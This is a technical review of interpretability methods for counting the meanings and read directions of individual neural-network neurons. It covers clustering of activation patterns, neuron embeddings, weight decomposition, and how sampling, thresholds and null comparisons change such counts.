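Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, cluster inputs by which units are on, ignoring how strongly each is active. They write this pattern as a binary code for each input. If two inputs to a ReLU network share a code, each neuron the code covers has the same gradient on both. Srivastava and colleagues had already clustered such codes in 2015 for a small handwritten-digit classifier.

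Two codes can be compared by their Hamming distance, the number of units that are on for one input and off for the other. The formula for the gradient shows how this relates to a single neuron. With one layer of ReLU units between the input site and the neuron, the gradients on two inputs differ by

g − g′ = sum of ±wᵢuᵢ over the units that changed state.

If all the vectors wᵢuᵢ are orthogonal and equally long, the squared distance between the gradients is proportional to the Hamming distance, so clustering the codes gives much the same result as clustering the gradients. In practice the weights differ, and a unit that has no effect on the neuron adds as much to the Hamming distance as one that affects it. Weighting each change by the squared length of wᵢuᵢ would make the comparison specific to one neuron.

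Black and colleagues studied whole layers and generally used codes that covered several layers. In GPT-2 small, many of the clusters had a clear theme, such as words for groups of patients in medical trials. This is some evidence that the pattern of active units carries meaning without the activation strengths. However, they judged the clusters by inspection, and clustering ordinary activations also gave mostly coherent groups in both GPT-2 small and the image network InceptionV1, so it is unclear how much the codes add. GPT-2 also uses GELU, so two inputs with the same code do not share an exact linear map.

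They also tested whether region boundaries follow differences in meaning. For pairs of images, they divided the Hamming distance between the codes by the distance between the activation vectors. The resulting boundary density corrects for the fact that images of different classes are usually further apart. In a trained InceptionV1, the density was higher between images of different classes than between those of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, grew towards the output, and was absent in an untrained network.

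A third prediction had only partial support. If a direction keeps its meaning only within boundaries, then lengthening an activation vector should change the predicted class where boundaries are dense. Black and colleagues found the densest boundaries about halfway between the original vector and zero. When they lengthened the vector, the predicted class often changed where there were few boundaries. The number of boundaries between two inputs is therefore an unreliable guide to how differently the network treats them.

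Some directions may also keep their meaning across many regions. Black and colleagues extracted 64 directions from the activations of one GPT-2 layer with non-negative matrix factorization, which describes data as sums of parts. The directions they examined mostly had a single theme, even though they passed through many regions. A list of features made region by region would include the same feature several times for such directions.

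Black and colleagues cluster the codes because there are too many regions to study one by one. But clustering assigns each input to only one group. If ten features can each be present or absent independently, there are 1,024 combinations, and clustering might need a separate group for each. Clustering contribution vectors or gradients has the same limitation. Clustering works best when a neuron's triggers rarely occur together, such as clocks and cauliflowers in photographs. In a language model, a single token's vector can contain many features at once. One method for language models, neuron embeddings, nevertheless clusters vectors much like those in PURE.

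## Neurons in language models

People can usually see at a glance what a cluster of photographs has in common, but the texts that activate a neuron take longer to read, and their common theme may lie anywhere in them. Researchers have still found several ways to sort the contexts that activate a language-model neuron. Most of these methods work at the neuron's own input, where the architecture already fixes the number of read directions.

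### Neuron embeddings

Let y be the normalized vector that enters an MLP layer and w the weight vector of a plain neuron. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, multiplies the two entry by entry:

e = (w₁y₁, w₂y₂, …, w_d y_d).

The elementwise product of w and y is a contribution vector whose entries add up to w · y. Bağcı and colleagues cluster the same product, but their y holds the activations of hidden neurons, whereas Foote's comes from the residual stream.

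Foote applied the method to every MLP neuron in GPT-2 small, in three steps.

1. Run the model on 10,000 web texts and keep examples that reach at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation, up to 100 per neuron. Foote keeps the first 100 above the cutoff instead of the strongest 100, to capture more varied behaviour.

2. Compute e at the token where the neuron is most active. The distance between two examples is one minus the cosine of their vectors.

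3. Merge the closest examples into groups, then the closest groups into larger ones, and stop when the remaining groups are more than 0.5 apart. This is hierarchical clustering.

One neuron in layer 7 splits into six clusters. Two of them, both about numbers of events, lie close together in the hierarchy. Foote found that such related triggers are quite common in GPT-2 small. Another neuron has one behaviour that occurs almost 50 times as often as its other. In a sample of at most 100 examples, only about two show the rare behaviour, so someone reading them could easily conclude that the neuron has a single meaning.

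To test whether the weights help, Foote also clustered the vectors y on their own. The table gives the distances within and between clusters, averaged across all neurons.

| Vectors clustered | Within clusters | Between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer input alone | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Layer input times weights | 0.21 | 0.73 |

Multiplying by the weights gives tighter and better separated clusters. Foote's diagrams use the average distance over pairs of examples as the distance between two groups, so a cutoff of 0.5 gives distances below 0.5 within clusters and above 0.5 between them for any data that form more than one group. The evidence for real groups is therefore the difference between the two rows, but the rows use different measures of distance. An outside measure, like the CLIP score that Dreyer and colleagues used for images, would be a stronger test.

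For a plain neuron, the gradient with respect to y is always a multiple of w, and the clusters give no information about it. Clustering the gradients from these strongly activating examples would give a single group for each of the model's 36,864 MLP neurons. This includes the neuron with six clusters of contexts, because the differences between those clusters come entirely from y.

The clusters also depend on the choice of coordinates, as the contribution vectors did in the dog-and-violin example. A rotation that places w along one axis would merge all examples with a positive w · y into one cluster. A rotation that makes all entries of w equal would make e a multiple of y, so the weights would have no effect and both rows of the table would be the same.

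Multiplying along the residual stream's axes sharpens the clusters, which would be hard to explain if those axes were completely arbitrary. Training may have given GPT-2's axes some meaning. Alternatively, any uneven set of weights may sharpen clusters, perhaps by reducing the influence of a few large coordinates that all contexts share. Multiplying each y by a different neuron's weights would help decide between these explanations. If the clusters were just as tight, the improvement would have little to do with what the original neuron reads.

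Foote proposes using the distances between neuron embeddings to measure polysemanticity, and tried adding them as a penalty when training a sparse autoencoder on a small digit classifier. With the penalty, the median of the units' mean distances fell from 0.21 to 0.08. The share of units that never activated fell from 23.8% to 3.7%, but replacing the classifier's hidden layer with the autoencoder's output lowered accuracy by 4.6 points instead of 1.5. The typical unit became active on more test images (32 instead of 7), which Foote tentatively attributes to broader but more coherent features. However, a unit can also lower the penalty without acquiring a single meaning if its weights concentrate on one coordinate, because its embeddings are then parallel for all activating inputs, however varied.

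### Sorting contexts by the other neurons

The axes are not arbitrary when the vectors consist of neuron activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski used such vectors to sort the contexts of 50 randomly chosen gated neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They represented each context by the activations of all neurons in the layer except the neuron under study and the eight most densely active ones. They then clustered these vectors using k-means with 16 clusters and cosine similarity.

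To check whether the clusters were distinct, the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the ten strongest contexts from each of two clusters and asked which cluster a held-out context belonged to. It chose correctly 93.3% of the time, where chance was 50%. It also matched clusters to the activations of a few other neurons with 76% accuracy, so each cluster tends to have its own small set of co-active neurons.

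The high accuracy is good evidence that each neuron has several distinguishable contexts, but weak evidence about how many, because Shabalin and Piotrowski fixed the number of clusters at 16 in advance. Suppose a neuron had five or six themes and k-means split each into about three clusters. Two randomly chosen clusters would then share a theme in about 2 out of 15 cases. A judge that guessed in those cases and was always right in the others would have an accuracy of 1 − ½ × 2/15 ≈ 93.3%, which matches the observed accuracy.

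Neuron 5039 illustrates the method's results. Its strongest positive activations occur on "red", "transparent", "clarity", "visible", "visibility", and words such as "display", "appear" and "redirect". Some of these words are related through sight, such as "transparent" and "visible". "Redirect" seems to be related to "red" only by spelling.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found two transcoder features that split off part of this mixture by responding to "red". They approximated the vector that one of these features writes to the residual stream by combining the output vectors of four neurons: neuron 5039, one neuron for colours, and two that respond to tokens such as "R" and "rid". The combination had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature's vector, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The meaning "red" therefore seems clearer in a few neurons together than in any one of them. Shabalin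 and Piotrowski caution that the two features often activate together, so the contexts may vary continuously instead of forming separate clusters.

Two further results suggest that transcoder features often subdivide neurons in this way. When a feature in one of their ordinary transcoders was active, the neuron with the most similar input direction was among the layer's 128 most active neurons 64% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. They also trained a transcoder in which each neuron has 16 features that can be active only when that neuron is highly active. This restriction raised the share of unexplained variance only slightly, from 0.195 to 0.221.

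The clustered vectors are the activations of other neurons, so they show what else is in the layer's input when neuron 5039 is active, but not how neuron 5039 responds to a change in that input. Its gradients lie in the plane of w_in and w_gate in every context. They could differ somewhat between "red" and "transparent", for example if "red" acted mostly through the gate, but k-means on other neurons' activations would not detect this. If both produce strong positive activations with similar gate and input values, both gradients lie close to the same effective encoder, w_in + w_gate.

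### Splitting the weights instead of the contexts

ROTATE, a method introduced in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), can also split a neuron's weight vector without running the model on any text. Multiplying a direction in the residual stream by the model's output matrix gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The scores have high kurtosis if a few are extreme and the rest are close to the average. Avrahamy and colleagues found that neurons already known to represent a single concept tend to have high kurtosis. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo 7B.

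ROTATE searches for a rotated copy v of the weight vector w whose token scores have high kurtosis, with a penalty for moving away from w. It then masks the tokens that stood out and searches again. After 50 rounds, the vectors it has found, called "vocabulary channels", together reconstruct w with a cosine above 0.95. Rotating the residual stream does not affect the result, because w and the output matrix rotate together and the token scores stay the same. ROTATE therefore avoids the problem with neuron embeddings, but it favours concepts that correspond to particular tokens.

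Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels on 100 random neurons from each of four layers, mostly using w_gate. A language model described each channel, then wrote texts that did and did not match the description. A channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. In a second test, a judge chose which of five channel descriptions explained an activating text. Four of the descriptions came from other neurons, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

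| Model and layer | ROTATE channels that passed | Best autoencoder baseline | Random channels | Correct description chosen, ROTATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 60% |

The random channels passed about a fifth of the time, although the test used a 5% significance level. A pass is therefore weak evidence for an individual channel. The large difference between ROTATE and the random channels is better evidence that ROTATE finds real parts of the weights.

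The most direct test removes a channel v, scaled to length one, from the weight vector:

w′ = w − (w · v)v.

Avrahamy and colleagues took the 1,000 examples that activated a neuron most strongly and assigned each to the channel whose dot product with the input was largest. Removing a channel brought the activation close to zero on the examples assigned to it but barely changed the activation on the others.

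Some of this contrast follows from how the examples were assigned. Removing v lowers w · x by (w · v)(v · x), and the assigned channel is the one with the largest v · x. Suppose w has length one and 50 channels each have a cosine of 0.5 with it but otherwise point in random directions. For an input with w · x = 4 and a standard deviation of 1 along the random directions, removing the assigned channel would lower w · x by about half, while removing a typical other channel would lower it by about a quarter. The reported contrast, between nearly everything and almost nothing, is much larger, which suggests that different inputs overlap with different parts of w_gate.

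The neuron's gradients stay in the plane of w_gate and w_in, so the channels, like the subunits in DUNE, do not add read directions to it. ROTATE's 50 rounds are a setting, so the method does not estimate the number of channels.

ROTATE does have an advantage in describing moderate activations. Avrahamy and colleagues combined its channel descriptions into descriptions of whole neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and a judge compared these with descriptions written from the texts that activate each neuron most strongly. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, the judge preferred the ROTATE descriptions in 63% to 69% of comparisons. This fits the view that the strongest examples show only some of what a neuron responds to.

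### Counting descriptions

*NeuronScope* reports a number of meanings per neuron, but gets it by clustering written descriptions of the neuron. GPT-4o reads texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes broad explanations, then splits them into separate statements of the form "This neuron activates when …". An embedding model turns each statement into a vector, and HDBSCAN groups the vectors. The minimum cluster size is two, so two similar statements are enough to count as a meaning. The table gives the range across four layers of the average number of meanings per neuron, with each average taken over the layer's 200 most frequently active neurons.

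| Model | Meanings per neuron |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 to 2.4 |

The paper's examples show why these numbers are hard to interpret. One neuron in layer 5 of Llama has three final descriptions: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns linked to notable institutions, and populated places anywhere in the world. Each description includes the one before it, so all three could describe a single trigger at different levels of detail. Another neuron's descriptions include both faulty code and unfinished code, and two others concern the start of a comment.

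The method can also make the opposite error, counting two unrelated triggers as one meaning, if GPT-4o summarizes them in one general statement and the next step fails to split it. The final descriptions predict activations on new text moderately well, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.66. They therefore contain information about the neuron, but overlapping descriptions could also predict activations this well. The method never uses the neuron's weights or gradients, so it cannot determine whether two descriptions correspond to different read directions.

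### One direction and many meanings

Shabalin and Piotrowski state that a neuron has a single direction for each sign of its activation. In the same paper, they split each neuron's contexts into 16 clusters that a judge can tell apart. These claims are compatible because texts with different meanings can all have vectors with a large component along the same direction. The direction is a property of the neuron at its own normalized input, and for a gated neuron it is an approximation that works best for strong activations.

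There is broad evidence that a single neuron can respond to many concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, reports that 50 random neurons, inspected manually, typically activated in several unrelated contexts. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept also respond to others. However, a neuron with only one direction at its own input could behave in all these ways, as the dog-and-violin neuron illustrates.

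A neuron that responds to several concepts may still preserve the differences between them in the size of its activation. Haider and colleagues found that different concepts tend to produce activations of different sizes, with little overlap. Suppose a ReLU neuron's activation is usually near 2 for dogs and near 5 for violins. A later layer could distinguish them from the activation alone, even though the gradient at the neuron's own input is w in both cases. A histogram of activations would therefore show a distinction that a count of gradient directions would miss.

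Whether the meanings also have separate directions is an open question only at earlier input sites. There, the contexts for "red" and "transparent" might reach neuron 5039 through different components, as the dog and violin detectors do in the earlier example, or through the same components, for instance if an earlier layer has already combined them into a general appearance feature. The clusters described so far are consistent with both possibilities.

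### First-layer neurons that read the surrounding text

The first layer is the easiest place to examine an earlier site, because only attention and normalization lie between the token embeddings and its neurons. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) studies six first-layer heads in GPT-2 small whose attention is spread widely and depends only weakly on what each token is.

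An attention weight is the exponential of a token's score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. For these six heads, the sum varies little between ordinary texts. Gibson therefore estimates it once, from a single "calibration text", and treats it as a constant. Each token then contributes to a neuron independently of the others, and the heads' combined effect on neuron j is approximately

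sum over tokens i of pᵢ × c_j(tokenᵢ).

Here pᵢ depends on the token's position, and c_j is a fixed score for each vocabulary word, derived from the model's weights and the calibration text. The result is a weighted count of words.

Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Its highest-scoring words include "favour", "centre", "organisation", "BBC" and "Sydney", and its lowest-scoring words include "favor", "center", "program" and "Texas". Gibson found it without a large collection of activating texts, and it was not active on the calibration text. Over 1,000 random web texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the heads' true contribution to the selected neurons. It was less accurate for texts with an unusual share of common words, such as the Bible. The analysis also fixes the current token as "the" and its position as the middle of the context.

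This structure limits how many directions the neuron can have at the token embeddings. With attention and normalization frozen, each head contributes one fixed vector to the gradient, scaled by the head's attention to the token. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in its first layer, so the gradients with respect to other tokens' embeddings span at most 12 dimensions. The gradient with respect to the embedding of the neuron's own token also includes w, which raises the maximum to 13.

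For the part from Gibson's six heads, the number of read directions may be much lower in practice. The heads weight positions in similar ways and depend only weakly on content, so their relative weights should change little from token to token. If these relative weights were constant, the heads' six vectors would always add up to a multiple of the same vector. "Favour", "BBC" and "Sydney" would then all affect neuron 704 through a single read direction, even at the token embeddings.

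The limit of 13 does not hold for the full gradient, because attention and normalization add terms that vary with the context. It also does not hold for deeper neurons, because the layers between them and the input have thousands of neurons that switch on and off.

### Gradients at earlier layers

| Input site | Directions per neuron |
|---|---|
| Own normalized input | One for a plain neuron, at most two for a gated one |
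| Token embeddings, for a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 small with attention and normalization frozen | At most 13 |
| Layers well before the neuron | Not measured |

No published study appears to have computed a single language-model neuron's gradients with respect to an earlier layer across many contexts and then clustered them. The last row of the table is therefore empty for language models, where the question matters most.

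Several studies have computed the necessary gradients for other purposes. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) used the gradients of hidden vectors with respect to the input tokens to estimate how much each token contributed. It kept only the length of each gradient and discarded its direction.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, come closest to the missing experiment. They take the gradient of a single neuron's activation with respect to each token embedding xᵢ and multiply it by the embedding:

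score of token i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ.

The list of scores is the neuron's input profile for that prompt. They computed profiles for 128 random neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on the 20 texts that activated each neuron most. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, a growing share of the score came from tokens further back. Clustering only the gradient at the neuron's own token position would therefore miss much of what drives neurons in later layers.

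ADAG uses these profiles to group neurons. It compares two neurons on the same prompt, averages the similarity over prompts, and also considers each neuron's effect on the output. On questions about state capitals, one group corresponded to Dallas and Texas. Setting it to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, "Austin", from 96.5% to 52.7%. The profiles therefore contain useful information about what neurons do, but they are unsuitable for comparing one neuron across contexts because their entries belong to token positions, and the fourth token of one text doesn't correspond to the fourth token of another. The score also reduces each gradient to a single number, so two gradients at right angles can have the same score.

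Connections from earlier neurons are a better basis for such a comparison. In earlier work on circuits, Arora and colleagues used RelP to compute how much each MLP neuron contributes to later ones. Clustering one neuron's incoming connections across contexts would be the language-model equivalent of PURE, and the coordinates would not be arbitrary. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that circuits for different inputs to the same task mostly use different neurons. If the same is true of the connections into a single neuron, two contexts with the same meaning could have quite different vectors, and clustering would then find too many groups.

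Neuron 5039 would be a good first test because its contexts already have labels. One could compute its gradients a few layers earlier for the "red" and "visible" contexts, with attention and normalization frozen, and compare the cosines within and between the two groups. If the two groups activate the neuron through separate routes, the cosines should be high within each group and lower between them. The control with random weight vectors would show how much of this difference comes from the contexts themselves.

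The choice of method could also affect the answer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between the component scores that RelP and a method based on integrated gradients gave on the same example. If clusters appeared under only one method, they might reflect how that method treats the layers in between more than how the neuron receives its input.

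## How sampling and thresholds change the count

Neuron 5039 would be a convenient first test because its contexts already have labels. For most neurons, a researcher must choose which contexts to sample, how to scale and compare their gradients, and what threshold separates a direction from noise. Each choice can change the number of directions found, especially when one of the neuron's triggers is rare.

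### A feature in 2% of the contexts

Suppose a neuron has one common trigger and one rare trigger, which occurs in 2% of the inputs that activate the neuron. If a clustering program needs at least five examples to form a group, the binomial distribution gives the chance that a random sample of activating inputs contains enough examples of the rare trigger.

| Inputs sampled | Expected examples of the narrow feature | Chance of none | Chance of at least five |
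|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 13% | 5% |
| 200 | 4 | 2% | 37% |
| 400 | 8 | 0.03% | 90% |

A larger sample doesn't help a rank summary in the same way. If the narrow feature's gradient is orthogonal to the common one and equally long, the eigenvalue shares are 0.98 and 0.02, so the participation ratio is 1/(0.98² + 0.02²) = 1.04 and the entropy rank is 1.10. These are the correct values for the whole population of activating inputs, so both round to one direction even when every input is used.

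Clustering can still find the narrow feature because it separates groups by similarity, even when a group holds little of the total energy. In a sample of 400, the eight or so gradients from the narrow feature have a cosine near 1 with one another and near 0 with the rest. A density-based method such as HDBSCAN will usually separate them if its minimum cluster size is five.

k-means is less reliable here. With two clusters, it looks for the split that most reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centres. Separating the narrow feature reduces that average by 0.98 × 0.02 × 2 ≈ 0.039, where 2 is the squared distance between orthogonal vectors of length one. Cutting the common group in half reduces it by about 0.98 × 0.64s², if the group's gradients are normally distributed with standard deviation s along the direction of the cut. The second reduction is larger once s exceeds 0.25.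 k-means then returns two halves of the common trigger and leaves the narrow feature inside one of them.

### Choosing contexts by activation

Many studies use only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, so they miss any trigger that produces moderate activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) divides the activations of each neuron in an image network into eight equal intervals between zero and the maximum. Neuron 136, for example, responds to snow in the top intervals and to dogs in the lower ones, and methods that explained only the top activations missed the dogs.

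Stratified sampling draws the same number of inputs from each interval. Suppose the inputs with the narrow feature all fall in one interval, which holds 4% of the activating inputs, and make up half of it. Drawing 12 inputs from each of eight intervals, 96 in total, gives an 81% chance of getting at least five inputs with the narrow feature. The chance is 5% with a random sample of 100 activating inputs.

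Stratification can also reduce the number of narrow examples. If the narrow feature lies in the interval nearest zero, and that interval holds 80% of the inputs, the same 12 draws contain 0.3 narrow examples on average, compared with 2 in the random sample. Sampling in proportion to the data can instead put too many points near zero. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) found this when choosing points along a direction in an image network, where most activations are near zero. Evenly spaced points gave more informative pictures. Using one random and one stratified sample covers both cases.

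Stratification helps more when activation strength separates the triggers well. Haider and colleagues found limited overlap between concepts in the neurons most strongly associated with them, but weakly associated neurons show much more overlap. A stratified sample also gives rare intervals too much weight in the gradient outer-product matrix. In the example above, about 6 of the 96 inputs have the narrow feature, which raises the participation ratio to 1.13. Weighting each input by its interval's true share brings the ratio back to about 1.04. Stratification therefore helps clustering find the feature but does not fix the rank summary.

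Several methods for labelling neurons in image networks use a fixed threshold that keeps only the top 0.5% of activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) showed in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that lowering this threshold favours some categories of label and penalizes others. They instead cluster each neuron's nonzero activations by size and find a label for each range.

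Some schemes combine a threshold with random sampling. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses one called MaxAct*, which stores the 1,000 strongest activations and draws 15 of them at random. Fifteen examples may be enough to describe a common trigger, but if the narrow feature makes up 2% of the stored activations, the sample has only a 26% chance of including it.

The definition of "active" also affects how methods compare. Bağcı and colleagues split neurons in a small Gemma 3 model and tested whether written explanations predicted when each subunit was active. When they counted any activation above 1% of a subunit's maximum as active, DUNE scored 75.9, below several sparse autoencoders. At a 25% threshold, it scored 85.5, above every other method.

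### Corpora, random draws and duplicates

A sample drawn from several combined corpora may still lack variety. In the BERT study, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of the ten highest activations in different corpora and found that only 38% of the pairs of ranges overlapped. When two ranges do not overlap, the top ten inputs from the combined corpora all come from the corpus with the higher activations. Sampling each corpus separately avoids this.

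Even within one corpus, the random draw of examples can affect a result more than what is being studied. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this for sparse autoencoder features. In the procedure they tested, one language model writes an explanation of a feature from examples that activate it, and another scores the explanation. They repeated the procedure with different random examples and computed the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features.

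For scores based on predicting activation strength, the correlation between features' scores on different draws was −0.02 in one model and −0.05 in the other, so a feature's score on one draw did not predict its score on the next. When only the wording of the explanation changed, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.93. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

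Averages hid much of this instability. In the smaller model, the mean score on a test of recognizing activating passages varied only between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, although the scores of individual features were unreliable. These scores are for written explanations, and gradient counts could be more stable. But a gradient count also starts from a sample of activating inputs, so a steady average over a layer is not evidence that the count for any one neuron is reliable.

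Near-identical contexts make a sample smaller than it looks. Licence notices and web templates recur almost word for word in large text collections. If 50 of 400 contexts are copies of one notice, they form a tight cluster and contribute an eighth of the energy, although they are effectively one observation. Removing near copies and limiting contexts per document prevents this.

Small samples also bias the participation ratio downwards, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) showed in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. For gradients of length one, without subtracting their mean, the reason is easy to see:

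1/(participation ratio) = average of (gᵢ · gⱼ)² over all pairs of contexts.

The average includes each context paired with itself, and these pairs always contribute 1. With n independent contexts, the expected value of the right-hand side is therefore

1/n + (1 − 1/n)/R,

where R is the true ratio. If R is 100, a sample of 100 contexts gives an estimate of about 50 and a sample of 400 gives about 80. If R is 1.04, the bias is negligible. It therefore matters mainly at early layers, where gradients vary a great deal between contexts.

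Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out the terms that pair a sample with itself. For gradients, one can also leave out pairs from the same document, which reduces the effect of duplicates.

### Scaling and sign

Scaling gradients to length one, as Bağcı and colleagues do with contribution vectors, gives every context the same weight.

Without scaling, long gradients can make up for a feature's rarity, as with the heavily weighted violin detector earlier. The participation ratio of 1.04 rises to 2 if the narrow feature's gradients are seven times as long as the common ones. A single unusual context can have the same effect. In a sample of 400, one gradient 20 times as long as the others supplies about half of the total energy. If the other gradients share one direction at right angles to it, the participation ratio is again about 2. It is therefore worth computing the count with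 and without scaling and checking which contexts supply most of the energy.

Clustering gradients by cosine similarity puts opposite gradients in two groups, even when they lie along one read direction. For a neuron that computes x₁², a small increase in x₁ raises the activation when x₁ is positive and lowers it when x₁ is negative. It makes sense to merge the two groups when counting read directions, but to keep them separate when predicting how a step will change the activation.

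k-means cannot use the absolute value of the cosine directly. One solution is to cluster the matrices ggᵀ instead of the vectors g. For gradients g and h of length one, the squared distance between these matrices is

|ggᵀ − hhᵀ|² = 2 − 2(g · h)²,

which is zero when h = −g.

### Clustering settings and eigenvalue cutoffs

The table compares the two DUNE settings described earlier with a third, all for the same layer of DINOv2. Higher coherence and predictability are better.

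| Patches per unit | Minimum cluster size | Minimum share of patches | Average subunits per unit | Coherence | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1,000 | 1.7% | 4.0 | 62.7 | 28.6 |
| 400,000 | 1,000 | 0.25% | 8.0 | 64.9 | 34.1 |
| 400,000 | 750 | 0.19% | 11.4 | 66.8 | 36.2 |

Lowering the minimum cluster size by a quarter raised the average count by more than 40%. Both quality scores kept rising as the count grew, so they do not identify a correct number. For the language model Gemma 3 270M, Bağcı and colleagues again used a minimum share of 0.25% and got about 26 subunits per neuron. They also changed how HDBSCAN selects clusters from its hierarchy, so the difference between 8 and 26 does not show that language-model neurons have more triggers. The 2% feature would meet every minimum share in the table but would fall below a 3% minimum.

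Eigenvalue cutoffs have a similar effect. Suppose the gradients have 4,096 entries and length one, and half of each gradient's squared length is random noise spread evenly over all directions. With 400 contexts, the common direction has an eigenvalue of about 0.49 and the narrow one about 0.01. Random-matrix theory puts the noise eigenvalues between about 0.0006 and 0.0022. The number of directions then depends on the cutoff:

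| Cutoff, as a share of the largest eigenvalue | Directions counted |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 0.1% | about 400 |

The last count is the number of contexts. The participation ratio is about 4, almost entirely because of the noise. A 1% cutoff works in this example but would fail with more noise or fewer contexts. A better cutoff than a fixed percentage is an estimate of the largest eigenvalue that noise alone would produce for the same number of contexts and dimensions.

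### Null comparisons and the polysemanticity index

A null comparison applies the same procedure to data that lack the structure in question, and the conclusion can depend on which null a study uses. In the BERT study, both annotators found a shared pattern in 80% of the ten-sentence sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of random sets, which makes the neurons seem meaningful. However, the figure for random directions was 82%, so the neurons do not stand out from them.

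Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, built null comparisons into a score for neurons in ResNet-50. For each neuron they take the 50 image patches that activate it most, convert them to vectors with CLIP, and divide them into two to five clusters with k-means. The score has three parts:

- How well separated the clusters are. The null applies random rotations to the vectors.
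- How closely the clusters match the images' class labels. The null shuffles the cluster assignments.
- How clearly each cluster matches one text description better than the next best. The null uses unrelated or shuffled descriptions.

For each part, they subtract the mean of 20 null samples and divide by the samples' standard deviation. They then convert each result to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is chance level, and multiply the three numbers. A neuron at chance on all three parts therefore scores 0.125.

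The null for cluster separation is flawed as described because it applies the same rotation to all 50 vectors, which leaves every distance between them unchanged. Rotation should therefore not affect how well separated the clusters are, and every neuron should score about 0.5. Yet Gupta and Kumar report that cluster separation alone perfectly distinguishes the later layer's neurons from the null, so the actual calculation may differ from the description. Rotating each vector independently would not be a good test either, because it would break up even a single tight group, and a neuron with one theme could then score above the null.

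This problem does not affect their causal test. For 10 high-scoring neurons, they replaced the patch that activated the neuron most in an image. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's typical range. A patch from another of the neuron's clusters or from an unrelated neuron lowered it. Putting the same-cluster patch elsewhere in the image had almost no effect, and changing a different part of the image did not raise the activation as much as the original replacement.

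The neuron's activation falls when patches are swapped in from another cluster, even though those patches strongly activate it in their own images. This suggests that the clusters differ in a way that affects the neuron, perhaps in the surroundings each kind of patch needs. It does not show that the clusters have different read directions, because swapping a patch changes many directions at once.

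The ranking of neurons is also unstable. Gupta and Kumar compared the ranking based on 50 patches with rankings based on fewer. The rank correlation rose from about 0.21 with 10 patches to 0.42 with 40. Even 0.42 is low, given that the top 40 patches are all among the top 50. The part of the index based on text descriptions had a correlation of only about 0.21 between two versions of CLIP's text encoder. The index may still be useful for finding candidates to examine, but it can't be used to count triggers. Its clustering step never considers fewer than two clusters, and Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that it may miss triggers that produce only moderate activations.

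### Checks on a gradient count

Split-half stability means dividing the contexts into two halves and estimating the directions separately in each. All contexts from one document should go into the same half, because duplicates split across the halves will make them agree. The similarity score that Bağcı and colleagues used for repeated runs would also work here. It penalizes groups without a partner, so if one run finds five groups and the other six, an average similarity of 0.90 falls to about 0.73.

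This test can reject a real but narrow feature. If we split 400 contexts in half, the chance that both halves contain at least five examples of the 2% feature is only 14%. With 800 contexts, the chance is about 81%. A less demanding test finds the cluster in one half and checks whether any contexts in the other half have gradients close to its centre. With 200 contexts in each half, the chance that a given half contains at least one example of the feature is 98%.

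A null for counting directions should have one known direction and realistic variation. At a plain neuron's own normalized input, any count above one indicates an error in the procedure, but this test is too easy because all the gradients are parallel. A harder test takes the gradients just before normalization, without holding the scale fixed. The neuron still has one weight vector, but its gradients now vary with the context. If the procedure finds three groups there, finding three groups at an earlier layer is weak evidence for three input directions.

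For the earlier layer, one can generate artificial gradients from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. These vary around one average direction but don't form separate clusters. Their eigenvalues match the real ones by construction, so this null model can only test for clusters. Replacing 2% of the artificial gradients with gradients along a new orthogonal direction shows whether the procedure would detect a narrow feature.

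Researchers should also report the count twice, once with normalization frozen and once with it live. A direction that appears only with live normalization probably comes from the changing divisor, while one that appears in both counts needs another explanation, such as a separate upstream route.

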